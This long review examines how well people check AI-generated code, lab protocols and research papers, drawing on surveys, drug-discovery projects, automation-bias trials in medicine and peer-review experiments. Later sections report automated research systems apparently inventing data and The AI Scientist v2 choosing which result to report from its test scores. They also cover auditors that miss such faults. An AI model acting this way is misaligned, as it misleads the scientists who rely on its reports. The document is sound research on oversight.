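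Running code before checking it does little harm in most analyses. A crash wastes a few seconds, and a wrong number hurts nobody until someone relies on it, so a check before the result is used can still prevent harm. Running the code first is riskier when the code does something irreversible, such as overwriting the only copy of a dataset. About one in ten accounts concerned computer systems and hardware, a category that includes code for controlling laboratory instruments.

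Running code also fails to reveal many faults. Suppose a researcher asks for code to join a table of 100 patients to a table of clinic visits. Eighty patients have one visit and 20 have two. The code runs without error, but the joined table has 120 rows, and the average age now counts 20 patients twice. Anyone who checked the number of rows would see the problem.

The accounts suggest that people adjust their checking to the task. For plotting, which the table leaves out, the main check was looking at the graph, and 56 of 100 accounts mentioned doing so.

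| Task | Accounts | Ran the code and did nothing else | Used more than one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and reshaping data | 121 | 26 (21%) | About half |
| Fixing errors | 88 | 31 (35%) | 33 (38%) |
| Mathematical and scientific computing | 59 | 7 (12%) | 34 (58%) |
| Statistical analysis | 55 | 7 (13%) | 28 (51%) |

In statistics and scientific computing, some respondents checked the code carefully. One ran it on a small dataset whose regression result was already known, and another compared its output with currents computed by hand. People fixing errors more often stopped once the error message disappeared. That may be enough for a missing bracket, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a researcher could also make the message disappear by changing something that should have been left alone. The respondents' accounts don't show which kind of fix they made.

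O'Brien and colleagues do not say that scientists check too little, since looking at the plot is probably enough to check a new colour scheme. They think it more useful to ask whether a check uses anything from outside the exchange between the person and the AI, such as a published result, a hand calculation or a colleague's opinion. At most 20 per cent of the accounts mention documentation or published work, a known result, another person or a hand calculation. In the rest, as far as the accounts show, the person who asked for the code also ran it and judged the result alone.

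### Confidence, experience and testing habits

Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could have done the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could judge its output. Confidence in judging the output was not reliably linked to the kinds of checks people reported, or to how many they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It correlated more strongly with confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30).

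This may be because short written accounts leave out much of what people did, or because trust in the tool partly replaces checking. O'Brien and colleagues say they cannot settle the matter with their data. Either way, a laboratory that asks its staff whether they feel able to judge AI-written code will learn something about how much they trust the tool, but very little about what they do with the code.

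More experienced programmers reported much the same checks as beginners, and no more of them. Their checks may still have been better, since "inspected the output" covers both a quick glance and a search for a particular fault, such as one respondent's check for asymmetry in a matrix that should have been symmetric. Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves for the task they described, while those with more experience tended to trust themselves more.

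The accounts come from a larger survey of 868 scientists who program, which O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) describe in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity*. The scientists' answers about their ordinary working habits help explain why formal checks are so rare in the accounts. Of the respondents, 191 had not heard of any of four standard practices: version control (recording every change to a program), code testing, code review, and continuous integration (running tests automatically whenever the code changes). Only 355 used version control most or all of the time. The survey also asked about three types of test, and for each type, fewer than half of the people who knew about it used it regularly.

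Still, people test and review code more often than their accounts of using AI suggest. Of the 506 people whose accounts O'Brien and colleagues could label, 28.7 per cent said that they used unit tests at least half the time in their programming generally, and 33.6 per cent said the same of code review. Yet only 2.8 per cent mentioned automated tests when describing their AI task, and 2.0 per cent mentioned a check by another person. Some of the gap must be harmless, since choosing the colour of a bar chart doesn't call for a unit test, and a colleague may review the whole program months later. But if the formal checks come later or not at all, the person using the AI is the only reviewer when the code first runs.

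O'Brien and colleagues also asked 623 users of AI tools how much more productive the tools made them. The best single predictor of their answers was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once (correlation 0.31). One question on the productivity scale was about producing more lines of code, which might have created the link by itself, but the correlation was still 0.28 without that question. People with less experience and people who used fewer of the standard practices also felt more productive.

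There is little evidence that people who check least feel they gain most. Respondents who accept 200 lines at once may still revise them, and some generated a large skeleton that they meant to rewrite. The number of lines accepted explained only about a tenth of the variation in the scores, and experience and working habits together explained about 4 per cent. The lower scores of people who test their code may also be accurate, because testing takes time and turns up faults. Still, a scientist's feeling of working faster is not a reliable sign that checking is keeping up.

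Both studies rely on self-report, and the errors could go in either direction. People forget small checks or don't mention them, which is why O'Brien and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, but people also like to sound diligent. The respondents were volunteers who answered in July and August 2025, when few of them used coding agents that run and repair their own code. Such an agent may run the code for the first time before the scientist has seen anything. Records of what people approve when they use these agents are better evidence of behaviour because they don't depend on memory.

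### A cloning project that left out scientists' judgement

In a project by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, scientists carried out protocols that GPT-5 proposed for improving a cloning method, but they had no part in judging them. The method inserts a gene for a green fluorescent protein into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. The project started from a commercial kit that joins the pieces in one tube at one temperature. Reactions were scored by how many bacterial colonies they produced compared with the standard kit. OpenAI chose this task partly because the score was clear and each cycle took only one or two days.

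GPT-5 proposed all 44 joining reactions from standardised prompts over the five rounds, with no input from the scientists beyond clarifying questions. In a separate single batch, it proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, and the team chose the one that performed best.

If a biologist had removed weak proposals or suggested a promising enzyme, nobody could have said how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. That is a good reason to exclude scientists' opinions from an experiment about what a model can do. But the fixed prompts also kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas when it might have refined the good ones, and OpenAI expects that a better balance between the two would have produced larger gains.

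People still chose the problem, the kit and the DNA, and wrote the prompts, which banned whole-cell extracts. They also did all the bench work, set the rule for what went into the next round, and designed the tests that showed whether the improvements were real.

Those tests mattered because the first screen had measured each reaction only once. For the retest, the team took the eight best reactions and used a wider range of DNA dilutions. Random error in the first measurements explains part of the fall in many of the results. Suppose ten reactions are all exactly as good as the standard one, and a single measurement is typically off by 30 per cent in either direction. The best of the ten will look about 46 per cent better than the standard, on average, because picking the highest measurement favours errors in the upward direction. The team also suspected a biological cause, that many of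 the top reactions sealed only one of the two joins in the ring and left the bacteria to repair the other, which made the results vary greatly from one attempt to the next.

One reaction from the fifth round did as well on the retest as it had the first time. It added two proteins, RecA and gp32, which help loose strands of DNA find their partners. When the team removed either protein, the reaction did worse than the standard kit, and with both it did 2.6 times better, over three independent experiments. These careful checks protected the conclusions from lucky measurements, but they all came after the scientists had run the proposals, so they could not have prevented harm from a dangerous proposal.

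This project does not show how often scientists would check AI proposals if they could choose whether to. The clarifying questions suggest that somebody read at least some of the protocols closely enough to find them unclear, but reading a protocol in order to follow it is different from judging whether it is sound. OpenAI does not describe any scientist refusing to run a reaction because it looked unsound. Replacing the scientists with a machine would not have removed much of a check on the proposals either. In a separate trial, a robot ran one of the improved reactions and got a 2.13-fold gain over the standard kit, compared with 2.39-fold when people ran it, although the robot's runs produced only about a tenth as many colonies.

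The scientists' instructions gave them no reason to judge the plans, so they were not careless to skip that step, and the work went well without it. The project is therefore better evidence that people can productively carry out dozens of AI proposals without reviewing them than that scientists will skip review when left to themselves.

### Who chose the experiments in Robin and Co-Scientist

People had more say in the projects that used Robin and Co-Scientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports how Gary Peltz used Co-Scientist to search for liver fibrosis drugs.

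| Project | Who picked the experiments | What people changed or added | What people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | GPT-5 | Postponed reactions that needed missing reagents | Nothing on scientific grounds, as far as OpenAI describes |
| Robin, eye disease | Scientists, from the top of Robin's ranking | Replaced the test particles and set the doses | Drugs lower in the ranking |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Oncologists, from 30 top-ranked proposals | Limited the system to about 2,300 approved drugs | 25 of the 30 |
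| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | Experts, who took the three top-ranked ideas | Added two ideas of their own for comparison | Ideas lower in the ranking |

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that people carried out the physical experiments while "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This slightly overstates Robin's role, because it produced outlines that scientists had to turn into working procedures. The scientists replaced the recommended cell fragments with beads and took doses from published work, using the highest when there were several. As a result, they tested ripasudil, the drug that performed best, at 100 micromolar and the next-best drug at 20. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses.

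The scientists did think about Robin's proposals, but mainly about how to carry them out. Neither account mentions a drug that the team dropped because the reasoning behind it looked wrong. Ghareeb and colleagues report that the scientists tested five drugs in the first round, while Rodriques and colleagues report ten. Ghareeb and colleagues list concentrations for 21 compounds, which would fit ten candidates in each of two rounds, since one candidate was a pair of drugs. If ten is right, the team tested a third of the first 30 proposals, not a sixth. This uncertainty is another reason to be wary of approval rates.

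The scientists might not have improved Robin's ranking by reordering it. Ghareeb and colleagues showed the same pairs of proposals twice to experts and to the language model that ranked the drugs. The experts chose the same proposal both times in 61 per cent of cases and the model in 88 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. The model could be consistently wrong, but if experts change their minds this often about which of two proposals is better, their choice from a ranked list is a weak test of any single proposal.

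The team did check Robin's data analysis, and the human analysis gave a much smaller figure for ripasudil. The human analysis also subtracted background signal, but that signal was minimal, so the extra step does not obviously explain the gap. Ghareeb and colleagues still kept Robin's 7.5-fold increase as the main result and gave the human figure in brackets.

The leukaemia study offers the strongest evidence of a real review before the experiments. Gottweis and colleagues gave oncologists the 30 top-ranked proposals, and the oncologists chose five. They preferred drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse and treatment resistance, and they considered earlier laboratory evidence. Three of the five drugs inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells.

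In a later round, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and it received no expert feedback before experts picked the top three. One, KIRA6, worked well against one type of leukaemia cell. The other two had little effect in the cells the team reports testing them in. The difference between three out of five and one out of three is much too small to show that closer expert involvement helped, and the later task was also harder.

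Gottweis and colleagues also report how long the experts spent, which is rare. In the leukaemia work, an expert wrote the initial request in less than an hour, and the final review and selection took roughly three hours. If those three hours covered 30 proposals, each got about six minutes. A specialist could rule out an obviously toxic drug in that time, but could hardly check the references behind the proposal. They present the short review as a benefit, since the scientists said the system did work that would otherwise take days or weeks.

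Choosing the best five proposals is also different from finding the bad ones. The oncologists were looking for promise, so most of the 25 they passed over may have been sound, and a dangerous proposal with an attractive mechanism might have made the shortlist. Gottweis and colleagues' system reviews its own proposals for safety and ethics before the experts see them. All its components ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0, so the proposer and the safety reviewer may miss the same problems.

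In the liver study, the scientists added two targets, chosen by Peltz, to the three that Co-Scientist proposed. Co-Scientist's targets were all proteins that affect how cells read their DNA. Two of them succeeded, but the drug against the third was ineffective and toxic. Both of Peltz's choices failed. These results could easily encourage a laboratory to trust the AI more next time, but they are weak evidence for doing so. If two of the five targets were going to succeed and the AI had picked its three at random, it would have picked both successes 30 per cent of the time.

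Guan and colleagues also followed the system's recommendation for a next step, which was to measure gene activity in single cells, and they did so in more than 600,000 of them. They describe the system suggesting this and the scientists agreeing, which doesn't show how closely they scrutinized the suggestion, if at all. Published papers rarely record plans that a team considered and dropped, so they probably make scientists look more compliant than they are.

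### Searches that the executor may never see

O'Brien and colleagues studied programming, and in Robin and Co-Scientist the software wrote and ran its own literature searches. So none of these studies shows how often people edit an AI-suggested query or paste it in unchanged. They do show why a bad search could get past a scientist who reads the resulting proposal carefully.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the component of Co-Scientist that reviews ideas by giving it ideas that researchers had already published, which should score low for novelty. Its average novelty score for them was 2.38 out of 10 with web search and 6.14 without it. A scientist who saw only the higher score would think that an old idea was fairly new, and the wording of the proposal might not reveal the mistake.

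Web search only partly solves the problem. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind a paywall, and it seldom finds failed experiments, because few people publish them. Missing the failed experiments may matter more for safety and cost. If three laboratories have tried a drug and given up, a literature search may find only the paper that first made it look promising. An experienced scientist might have heard about the failures from colleagues, but a newcomer probably would not.

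Ghareeb and colleagues describe one occasion when people went back to a search. After Robin suggested Y-27632, the first drug to show a clear effect, they looked for the source of the idea and found that Robin's literature search had included a single paper showing that the drug helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors swallow more material. The check was useful because it showed that the idea had a real but narrow basis. But it covered only what the search had found, and somebody would have to search again in a different way to learn what it had missed.

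Some of the programming accounts include a small version of the same problem. Researchers asked an AI which packages (sets of ready-made functions) in R, a programming language for statistics, could carry out a particular statistical method, or which functions could detect a sudden change in a series of data. If the AI leaves out the most suitable package, code using the one it suggests may still run without errors and give plausible output. A researcher would have to consult another source to discover the omission, and only 8.9 per cent of all the accounts mention documentation or published work.

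## When people check, do they notice the errors?

People often miss the errors. Researchers have seldom tested whether bench scientists catch mistakes in AI protocols, so most estimates come from similar situations, in which doctors judge scans or patients after seeing wrong AI advice, or scientists review manuscripts that contain deliberate errors. In the medical experiments, doctors followed wrong advice between a quarter and four-fifths of the time, depending heavily on their experience and the form of the advice. Journal reviewers typically report a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers plant.

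### Wrong advice about scans and patients

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists were shown a suggested category for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results alongside other studies of AI in diagnosis.

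| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the closest measure here of how often radiologists noticed the errors. It slightly understates that rate, because a radiologist who rejected the wrong suggestion but chose a different wrong category counts as having missed the error. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from bad advice, since the correct suggestions must have helped some readers.

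It is hard to say how much of this would happen in a laboratory. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the test were wrong, far more than one would expect from a product in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists also had an easier job than a scientist would in one respect, because the evidence was in the image and a careful second look might have settled the matter. A scientist who reads that a drug blocks a certain protein usually has to look elsewhere to find out whether it does.

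Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a smaller experiment, described in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seems to have removed the effect altogether. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readings, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

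Radiologists who specialise in one kind of image gain experience from thousands of similar cases. Few scientists have comparable experience with AI proposals, which can cross several fields in one plan. A cancer biologist may be very experienced in cell culture but inexperienced in statistics, so a different row of the mammogram table could apply from one paragraph of a protocol to the next.

Doctors also find wrong advice hard to resist when it comes in a language model's fluent sentences. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions one group received for three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which did not make them immune to the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot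 show how much the course helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without any advice.

People may miss errors more because they are following advice than because the advice comes from an AI. Sánchez reports that wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A student may likewise be no more critical of a professor's flawed protocol than of a chatbot's. Laboratories have always had some of this problem, though an AI can send them far more protocols than a professor could.

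People who agree with an AI's error would sometimes have made the same error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant followed each conversation and listed likely diagnoses, but the doctors could see the list in only some of the consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see the list and 38.8 per cent of the time if they could not.

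The 17-point difference could be due to chance, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. But the hidden list is a useful control that many studies lack. Anyone who counted every match as automation bias would have blamed the AI for about three times as many errors as it could have caused. Scientists and language models learn from much of the same published literature, so a plan that rests on a famous but mistaken paper could look sound to both, and paying more attention would not help the scientist much.

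The absence of a prompt can mislead people as well. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent without the prompts to 39 per cent with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with cases the AI got wrong. Still, the result bears on literature searches, where the fault is often a missing paper. A scientist with a long, tidy list of references may be less likely to look for the missing paper than a scientist with no list.

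### Do explanations expose the errors?

An explanation should help people notice an AI's errors, because it gives them something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one image. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes, in one of three forms.

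| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (may be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with a short reason for each | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (may be chance) | 63–80% for the top one |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

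Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, but they repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer (last column). This does not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did better partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps, and probably also because they accepted more of its right answers. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three forms or wrong in all three, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant, though that comparison drops some of the cases where advice mattered most.

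In each range in the last column, the lower figure is for sound explanations and the higher one is for unsound explanations. Radiologists accepted the wrong diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was unsound. If they had been checking the explanations closely, one would expect them to accept it less often.

The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those the right one was further down the list. On average, each radiologist who saw the ranked list would have repeated four or five wrong diagnoses, compared with one or two in the other groups.

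Robin and Co-Scientist both give scientists ranked lists with a short argument for each item. The parallel with diagnosis is imperfect, because a patient usually has one disease whereas several drugs may be worth testing, so a scientist who starts at the top of the list may be doing nothing wrong. But the experiment does undermine the idea that a list of alternatives makes people more critical of the top-ranked item.

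Other evidence on explanations is also discouraging. Sánchez notes that many explanations of AI output are approximations computed afterwards by a separate method, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. These explanations can raise a doctor's trust without making it easier to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Warnings seem to do little better. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, guidance for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. It acknowledges that such findings come from other kinds of imaging and that nobody has yet run a comparable test on sonographers. Applying them to laboratories requires further extrapolation.

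How hard the AI's output is to check may matter more than the explanation. Liu, Han and colleagues report that people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI has helped doctors most in reading scans and in colonoscopy because it points to a spot the doctor can quickly inspect, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. A protocol contains both kinds of claim. An executor can check a conversion from nanolitres to microlitres in under a minute, but checking whether a drug's target is active in the chosen cells may take an afternoon in the library or an extra experiment. If Sánchez is right, people should catch most slips and miss most errors of reasoning, which is what the middle position predicts.

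### Doctors who kept their own judgement

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a trial by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. To check whether the doctors had simply adopted what the chatbot wrote, the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes alone which patients had come with a report, and did little better than guessing. Notes for patients with and without a report did not differ significantly in history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

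The trial involved real patients, and the doctors would have faced the consequences of their mistakes, so it deserves more weight than a simulation on the question it tested. It shows that doctors do not necessarily copy an AI's assessment, even when they are busy and most of them call the reports useful. But the researchers planted no errors in the reports. If the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike whether the doctors checked the reports, copied them or ignored them. The notes directly contradicted the reports in only 2.8 to 5.7 per cent of cases, although many notes left out the relevant part and could not be compared.

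The doctors spent about 15 seconds on each report, too little time to be misled by it much or to review it. They could reach a decision without it by questioning and examining the patient. Someone executing an AI proposal usually has no such alternative, because a technician who ignores the protocol has nothing to carry out. The reassurance from this trial therefore applies mainly to scientists who had already formed a view of what experiment to do.

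People also turn down good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so physicians who had copied its answers would have done much better than those who used their judgement. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have prompted it clumsily, held on to a first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists rejecting sound AI output as a recognised bias, called algorithmic aversion.

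In the mammogram experiment, the same radiologists both departed from correct AI suggestions and failed to correct wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong category about 20 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, and the right category about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Judged by these two figures, their disagreement with the AI was almost useless as a sign that the AI had made a mistake. Very experienced radiologists departed from right suggestions 18 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 46 per cent of the time, so they had a real but modest ability to tell the two apart.

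As an illustration, suppose a very experienced scientist did equally well on 200 proposals, 4 of them faulty. On average, the scientist would catch 1.8 of the faulty ones and object to 35 of the 196 sound ones, so about 95 per cent of the objections would be mistaken. In practice people would ask a question before stopping an experiment, and many false alarms would end there. But a colleague who was wrong that often might well stop objecting, or the others might stop listening.

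A person can miss many of an AI's errors and still do better with it than without it. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading. The completed trial found no difference in specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The family doctors in the Spanish experiment had a correct diagnosis among their top three 75 per cent of the time when they could see the assistant's list, and 62 per cent when they could not. This comparison between results with and without AI is the one that matters for most research, though not where a single missed fault could be dangerous.

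### Errors planted in scientific papers

Peer review is the closest scientists come to being tested on how well they check proposals, because researchers have repeatedly planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports mentioned an average of two each.

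Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to some 600 of the same journal's reviewers. On average, the reviewers reported 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent of the errors. Training made only a small difference. Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others, and some errors were much easier to find than others.

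These figures probably understate what reviewers noticed, because the researchers could count only what people wrote down, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list a third. A low detection rate for each error also makes review look worse than it is when a paper contains many errors. If a reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of spotting each of nine errors, independently, the chance of missing all nine is only 4 per cent, so the paper would seldom get through unquestioned. At the bench, a protocol with a single fault in an otherwise sound plan gives its reader only one chance to find a problem, and at the same detection rate it would get through 70 per cent of the time.

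The reviewers were scientists judging work in or near their own fields, so this is the best available evidence on how well scientists notice faults. But a strange result in a manuscript can lead a reviewer to look for a flaw in the method, and a proposal has no results yet. On the other hand, an executor has to work through every step of a protocol, while a reviewer can skim a methods section.

The 30 per cent figure also helps in interpreting reports that people checked an AI's work and found nothing wrong. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had them propose untested laboratory experiments in a sixth. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs. Where people did the checking, this is only limited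 evidence that the work was correct. If the checked part contained five major errors and they had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each, they would still have missed all five about 17 per cent of the time. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months, and say they may lack the ability as well as the time to check some results.

### Papers by AI systems, with and without the files

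Reviewers cannot notice a fault that leaves no trace in the material they receive. Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon caught two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, apparently inventing data. In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) collected projects by these systems and had an auditor judge whether each contained a given fault. The auditor was right 53.7 per cent of the time from the finished paper alone, when guessing would give 50, and 81.5 per cent of the time with the logs and code as well.

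The auditor was a language model, so neither figure estimates how often people notice such faults. The preprint, which Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) posted under nearly the same title, identifies the model as a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and describes the test in more detail. They gathered 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. They labelled the projects by hand, and where a fault was rare, they inserted it, for example by rewriting code so that the training data included the test data. The preprint's overall results were lower, at 51.4 and 74.0 per cent.

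| Fault (preprint figures) | Auditor's accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy or unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Using a misleading measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking results after seeing the test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47 per cent of the faulty projects and 44 per cent of the sound ones, which is close to guessing. Given the files as well, it flagged 78 per cent of the faulty projects and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Detection of data leakage improved most, which makes sense because leakage occurs in the code and a paper can leave it out.

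A human reader would probably also find more errors with the files than with the paper alone, because some faults appear only in the files, but the gain would probably be smaller. A language model can read thousands of lines of logs in a minute, while a scientist with an hour will read only some of them. For proposals, the equivalent of the logs is the record of what the system searched, which options it discarded and how it scored the rest. An executor who receives only a protocol and a persuasive summary is in the same position as the auditor who had only the paper.

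FARS, a system from the company Analemma, chooses topics, runs experiments and writes papers without human help. It produced 166 papers in 417 hours. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited volunteers with experience of peer review, mostly doctoral students, and 55 of them wrote 282 valid reviews covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers had each paper's code, logs and raw data, and were told to check its claims against them. They formally flagged an integrity problem in 16.7 per cent of the reviews and 27.9 per cent of the reviewed papers.

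Tang and colleagues say that this kind of audit reliably surfaces the errors visible in the code. They planted no errors, however, so they cannot know what the reviewers missed, and the flags suggest that reviewers missed or disagreed about a good deal. If reviewers had agreed perfectly, the share of papers with at least one flag would have been about the same as the share of reviews with a flag, roughly 17 per cent. If each reviewer had flagged one paper in six at random, about 30 per cent of papers would have had at least one flag. The actual share was 27.9 per cent, much closer to the random case. Reviewers may have differed partly in where they drew the line between a flaw and a violation, but a laboratory relying on one reviewer would still have had a rather different list of bad papers from a laboratory relying on another.

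Some reviewers also noticed problems without formally flagging them. Tang and colleagues used a language model to classify the written comments. By its classification, 44 per cent of the reviews described at least one integrity problem, far more than carried a formal flag. Reviewers flagged 20 of the 22 cases in which they mentioned an invented method or baseline, but only 22 of the 64 in which they mentioned a seriously flawed experimental design. Tang and colleagues think reviewers were right to distinguish fabrication from ordinary weakness. But an AI proposal has no results to fabricate yet, so a flawed design is one of the main things that can be wrong with it.

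These reviewers worked under better conditions than most executors will have. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had a list of eight kinds of problem to look for, and picked papers in their own areas. They also had the finished work, with all its numbers. About three-quarters used a language model while writing their reviews, mostly, they said, to polish or summarise.

### Faults that no single proposal shows

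A reader who judges each proposal correctly can still miss a fault in how a person or system chose between them. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five versions of a project, ranked by how well each had done on the training and validation data, and let its scoring component choose one to report. The system usually chose the best. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the version with the weakest training results had the strongest test result. The system chose that version 49 per cent of the time, having never chosen it before.

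Each of the five versions would pass as a reasonable experiment. The problem is that the system used the test scores to choose which one to report, and a reader who sees only that version cannot tell that there were four others. The same thing can happen with proposals. If a system designs 50 experiments and puts forward the one most likely to give a striking result, the scientist who reviews it may mistake it for a typical one.

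A research programme can also drift from its original topics. Analemma gave FARS nine topics and let it explore beyond them. Of the 166 papers, 94 fell outside the nine, including 13 on AI safety, as many as on the most popular original topic. The shift was harmless and the company had allowed it, but the reviewers, who chose papers to suit their own interests, were badly placed to notice it. Tang and colleagues could describe it because they had sorted the whole collection by subject.

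Even a reviewer who sees every proposal may find it hard to notice a gradual shift in the experiments' aim if he or she compares each proposal only with the one before. Suppose each proposal keeps 95 per cent of the previous one's aim, however a particular laboratory might measure that. Each change would look small, but after twelve of them only 54 per cent of the original aim would be left.

Checking can itself push researchers toward safe work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically for journals. Authors choose between safe work, designed to win acceptance, and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement from surface signs. Let *x* be the share of authors who do safe work and *y* the share of reviews that are quick. The extra reward for safe work is α + β*y*, which rises as quick reviews spread,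 because quick reviewers favour papers that look familiar and complete. The extra reward for quick reviewing is γ + κ*x*, which rises as safe papers multiply, because they take little effort to produce and add to reviewers' workload.

In the worked example, authors do better with safe work once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, and reviewers do better with quick reviews once more than half of authors do safe work. Above both thresholds, each habit encourages the other until everyone has adopted both. Below both, both habits disappear. If only one threshold is passed, the outcome depends on where the field starts and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. When everyone has adopted both habits, authors publish just as many papers, but the scientific value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39.

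Those numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If safe papers are worth more than exploratory ones, the same change in behaviour raises the value to 0.78. The model shows only that such a trap is possible. A laboratory could fall into a version of it if its AI system learned from past approvals and proposed more of the kinds of experiment people had approved most readily. Every proposal might then be sound, and reviewers would be right to find no errors. To see the problem, someone would have to compare a year's proposals with the questions the laboratory set out to answer, and look for questions that the proposals no longer addressed.

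## Does checking survive workload and repetition?

Checking only partly survives workload and repetition. Some current systems can produce more in a day than a scientist could check in a week, and many scientists who save time with AI seem to spend no more than an hour or two a week checking its output. The best data on repetition come from software, where paid testers stopped about one dangerous command in six early in a session and about one in twenty after 50 or more prompts. Applying those figures to laboratory work is an extrapolation.

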